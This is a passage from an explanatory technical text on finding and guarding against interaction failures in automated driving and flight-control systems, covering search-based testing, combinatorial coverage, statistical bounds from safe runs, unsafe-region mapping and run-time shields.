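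The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours, over 20 searches:

| What guides the search | First set of rules | Second set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe overriding and closeness to a violation | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every search executed every branch of the integration component, so a search could reach full code coverage and still miss most of the known failures. IEE's engineers looked at four failures chosen at random. They had not known about any of them, agreed that all four came from interactions, and found ways to prevent them by changing the rules. In later work, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) addressed automatic repair of such failures in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*.

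The features were models built in the engineering tool Simulink, and the paper does not describe any of them as learned. The search treats them as black boxes, so it could also test neural networks. But it requires access to each feature's separate command and to the branches of the integration component. If that component were also a neural network, it would have no readable branches for the search to target.

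The score for unsafe overriding also assumes that harder braking is always safer. This is reasonable in these tests because there is no car behind, but it means the search can't find cases where emergency braking causes a rear-end collision.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose simulation over model checking because models with so much continuous calculation are generally too large for model checkers or incompatible with them.

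### Whole driving systems

*MoDitector* (2025) points out that in a complete driving system, engineers often can't tell whether a crash began in planning or in the perception and prediction modules that feed it. It therefore searches for failures caused mainly by one chosen module. This helps with ordinary faults, but an interaction failure may not originate in any single module.

In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) search for interactions between cars. In their opening example, a self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted one, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each reacts to the other.

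The tool EVITA records an interaction whenever a car changes its planned path and a nearby car, traffic light or road sign probably explains the change. Its optimiser favours scenarios with many interactions, kinds of interaction that earlier scenarios lacked, and as few cars as possible, because a scenario with two cars is much easier to debug than one with eight.

On an urban map with cars running Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, defined by the point, speed and angle of impact. An earlier tool, DoppelTest, found 30 of four types. Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions produce more varied collisions. Their highway and suburban results support this, but the Apollo results don't, because DoppelTest produced slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA and far fewer kinds of collision.

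EVITA also counts every collision without rerunning it against scripted traffic, so some of the 53 may be failures of one car that a conventional test would also have found. The 2018 study reran failures with a single feature, which is a better test of whether a failure comes from an interaction.

### Choosing what to test together

Apollo's 18 models form 153 pairs and 816 triples. Kästner and colleagues report that engineers commonly inspect pairs of components by hand, looking for shared resources or conflicting goals. If each inspection took an hour, the pairs would take about four working weeks and the triples about 20.

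Combinatorial testing saves time by covering many pairs of settings in each run. Suppose three altitude controllers can each be on or off. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to cover every pair. One has all three controllers off, and each of the others has a different single controller off. For any two controllers, these tests include both on, both off, and each one on without the other.

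With 18 components, eight tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of every pair. The engineer turns all the components off in one test, then turns each component on in four of the other seven, choosing a different four for each component. Any two of these sets of four share at least one test, because there are only seven to choose from, and each set contains a test that the other lacks.

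Tests that cover every pair of controllers can still miss a failure. If each of the three altitude controllers corrects 0.9 times the deviation, all four tests pass, because the loop diverges only when all three are on.

Khoshmanesh and colleagues cite several studies in which most feature interactions involved just two features. In one of their examples, an email program's encryption and forwarding features each work alone, but together they forward a secret message as plain text because the person forwarding it doesn't have the new recipient's key. The finding is a good reason to start with pairs in ordinary software, but it is less reassuring for controllers that act on the same plant, where small effects from many components can add up.

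The bigger problem is that learned models are rarely optional. A car runs its object detector and planner all the time, so one normal drive covers all 153 pairs in the on-off sense, but the values the models exchange vary. Even if each model sent only one number, divided into 100 ranges, each pair would have 10,000 combinations of values. An engineer can't set those values directly, because the models compute them from the scene.

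Timing and order also matter. Kästner and colleagues describe two blog plugins, one that replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it damages the weather tag. In the altitude example, a test that runs both controllers covers the pair but can still pass if it stops before the failure appears.

### What 10,000 safe runs establish

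Sampling can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, even when nobody can analyse the system. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if no run fails, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or 0.0003 for 10,000 runs.

The size of the networks doesn't affect this calculation, but rare failures require many runs. To put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, an engineer needs three million safe runs. If each takes a minute, that is almost six years of computing on one machine, although many machines can share the work.

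The runs must be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate, so tests chosen by an optimiser don't qualify. If an engineer repairs the controller until it passes the same 10,000 tests, the formula can't be applied to those results. The repairs may suit those tests in particular, so the repaired controller needs new tests.

The conditions matter most when people are part of the system. In VerticalCAS, a pilot can follow up to 59,049 sequences of accelerations over ten steps. If a simulator chose each of three accelerations with equal probability at every step, a failure that needs one particular sequence would occur on average once in 59,049 runs, and 10,000 runs would miss it 84% of the time. The limit of 0.0003 would be correct for the simulated pilot, but a real pilot who habitually responded in exactly that way would encounter the failure far more often.

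Run length is also one of the sampled conditions. When the two altitude controllers together correct 2.01 times the deviation at each step, a deviation that starts at 1 takes 232 steps to exceed 10. If the limit is 10 and every run starts between −1 and 1 and lasts 100 steps, all 10,000 runs pass, although longer runs could exceed the limit.

### Mapping one network's unsafe decisions

Sampling can also help to locate failures. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map the unsafe region of a network, meaning all the inputs for which it chooses a forbidden action. Finding this region exactly is even harder than deciding whether it is empty. These are the results for a vertical collision-avoidance network:

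| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Reported error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP uses bounds on the network, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe give probabilistic guarantees. The reasoning behind these guarantees resembles the 3/n rule. If 1,000 random inputs from a small box all lead to the forbidden action, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of the box is safe.

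RF-ProVe is about 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but it misses 9.5% of the unsafe region. This is acceptable for deciding where to collect more training data, one of the uses Marzari and colleagues suggest. It is more serious if a guard relies on RF-ProVe's map of the unsafe region, because the guard would not react in the missed part. Even a small missed part may matter if the system often visits it.

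These maps all describe single decisions, so they would not show that the two altitude controllers diverge together. They are most useful for finding bad decisions, which an engineer can then use as starting points for a search of the whole loop.

### A shield and its backup controller

One type of run-time guard, a shield, checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The replacement usually comes from a backup controller that is simple enough to verify.

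Suppose wind can move the aircraft by up to 0.1 at each step, and the backup corrects half the deviation. From anywhere between −1 and 1, the backup brings the aircraft to between −0.6 and 0.6, so it can keep the aircraft in the original range forever. The shield lets the two altitude controllers act only if the next deviation is certain to stay in that range:

1. At a deviation of 0.5, the controllers ask for a total correction of −1.2. The next deviation will lie between −0.8 and −0.6, so the shield allows it. Without wind, it is −0.7.
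2. At −0.7, the controllers ask for +1.68. The next deviation could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.08. This could exceed 1, so the shield uses the backup's correction of +0.35 instead, which leads to between −0.45 and −0.25.

The proof covers the backup, the plant and the shield's check. It doesn't depend on the networks, so it would still hold if they had billions of neurons.

If there is still no wind, the shield intervenes at every third step. The aircraft stays within its limits but never settles. An engineer who checked only for violations would not notice that the two networks are unstable together, so recording every intervention is worthwhile.

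Xiong and Jagannathan built shields of this kind from several linear controllers, switching to a new one every 100 steps. On a task of flying a drone in wind, ordinary training caused 864,467 safety violations, while training with the shield caused none. The shielded controllers also earned more reward on 19 of the benchmarks, so shielding didn't necessarily reduce performance.

Xiong and Jagannathan's largest verified backup controls a system with 896 state variables, far more than other closed-loop methods have handled. Finding and verifying it took about 49 minutes on average. But the system consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, which seem to fly independently, so the result provides little evidence about interactions. Marzari and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states. Part of this difference in scale is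 that Xiong and Jagannathan's plants are linear, which makes their reachable sets much easier to compute.

The guarantee also requires that the disturbances stay within known limits and that the system start in the verified region. The proof covers only 500 or 1,000 steps, depending on the task. If the real plant is nonlinear, the engineer has to include the linear model's error in the disturbance.

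### When the guard joins the failure

A guard also acts on the plant, so it can contribute to an interaction failure. Suppose the two altitude controllers come from different manufacturers and each has its own shield, which doesn't model the other controller. At a deviation of 1, each shield predicts that its own controller will bring the aircraft to −0.2 and allows the action. The two corrections add up and take the aircraft to −1.4, outside the permitted range. The remedy is to put one shield after the point where the commands combine, or to give each shield a contract that limits what the other controller can do.

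SafeDrive shows that conflicts between guards also occur in industrial designs. Pedestrian protection and emergency braking are both guards, and many of the failures the search targeted arise when the integration component overrides a guard's command. Problems can also arise once the danger has passed, when both features accelerate the car back to its earlier speed. If the car has since entered a zone with a lower speed limit, that speed is no longer legal, and the integration component has to choose between the guard and traffic sign recognition.

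Default rules, such as taking the lowest suggested speed, help with some conflicts, but each rule has to suit its domain. Kästner and colleagues also mention averaging, which works for conflicting room temperatures. Averaging would be dangerous for steering, because the average of "swerve left" and "swerve right" is driving straight into the obstacle.

Guards can also take over too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the guard waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down and hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The guard has to act at least 50 metres away, so its model must include the delay.

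Suppose a lorry is close behind, and a second guard limits braking to 3 m/s² to prevent a rear-end collision. The car now needs 77 metres to stop, including the 10 metres it travels during the delay. When the front guard acts at 50 metres, no permitted action is safe. Each guard is correct on its own, but choosing the lowest speed prevents the front collision by causing the rear one. The car avoids both if it starts braking 77 metres away, but the front guard will only act that early if its designers accounted for the lorry. Guards are usually short programs with a few variables, such as speed and distance, so engineers can often verify them together even when the networks they supervise are far too large to verify.
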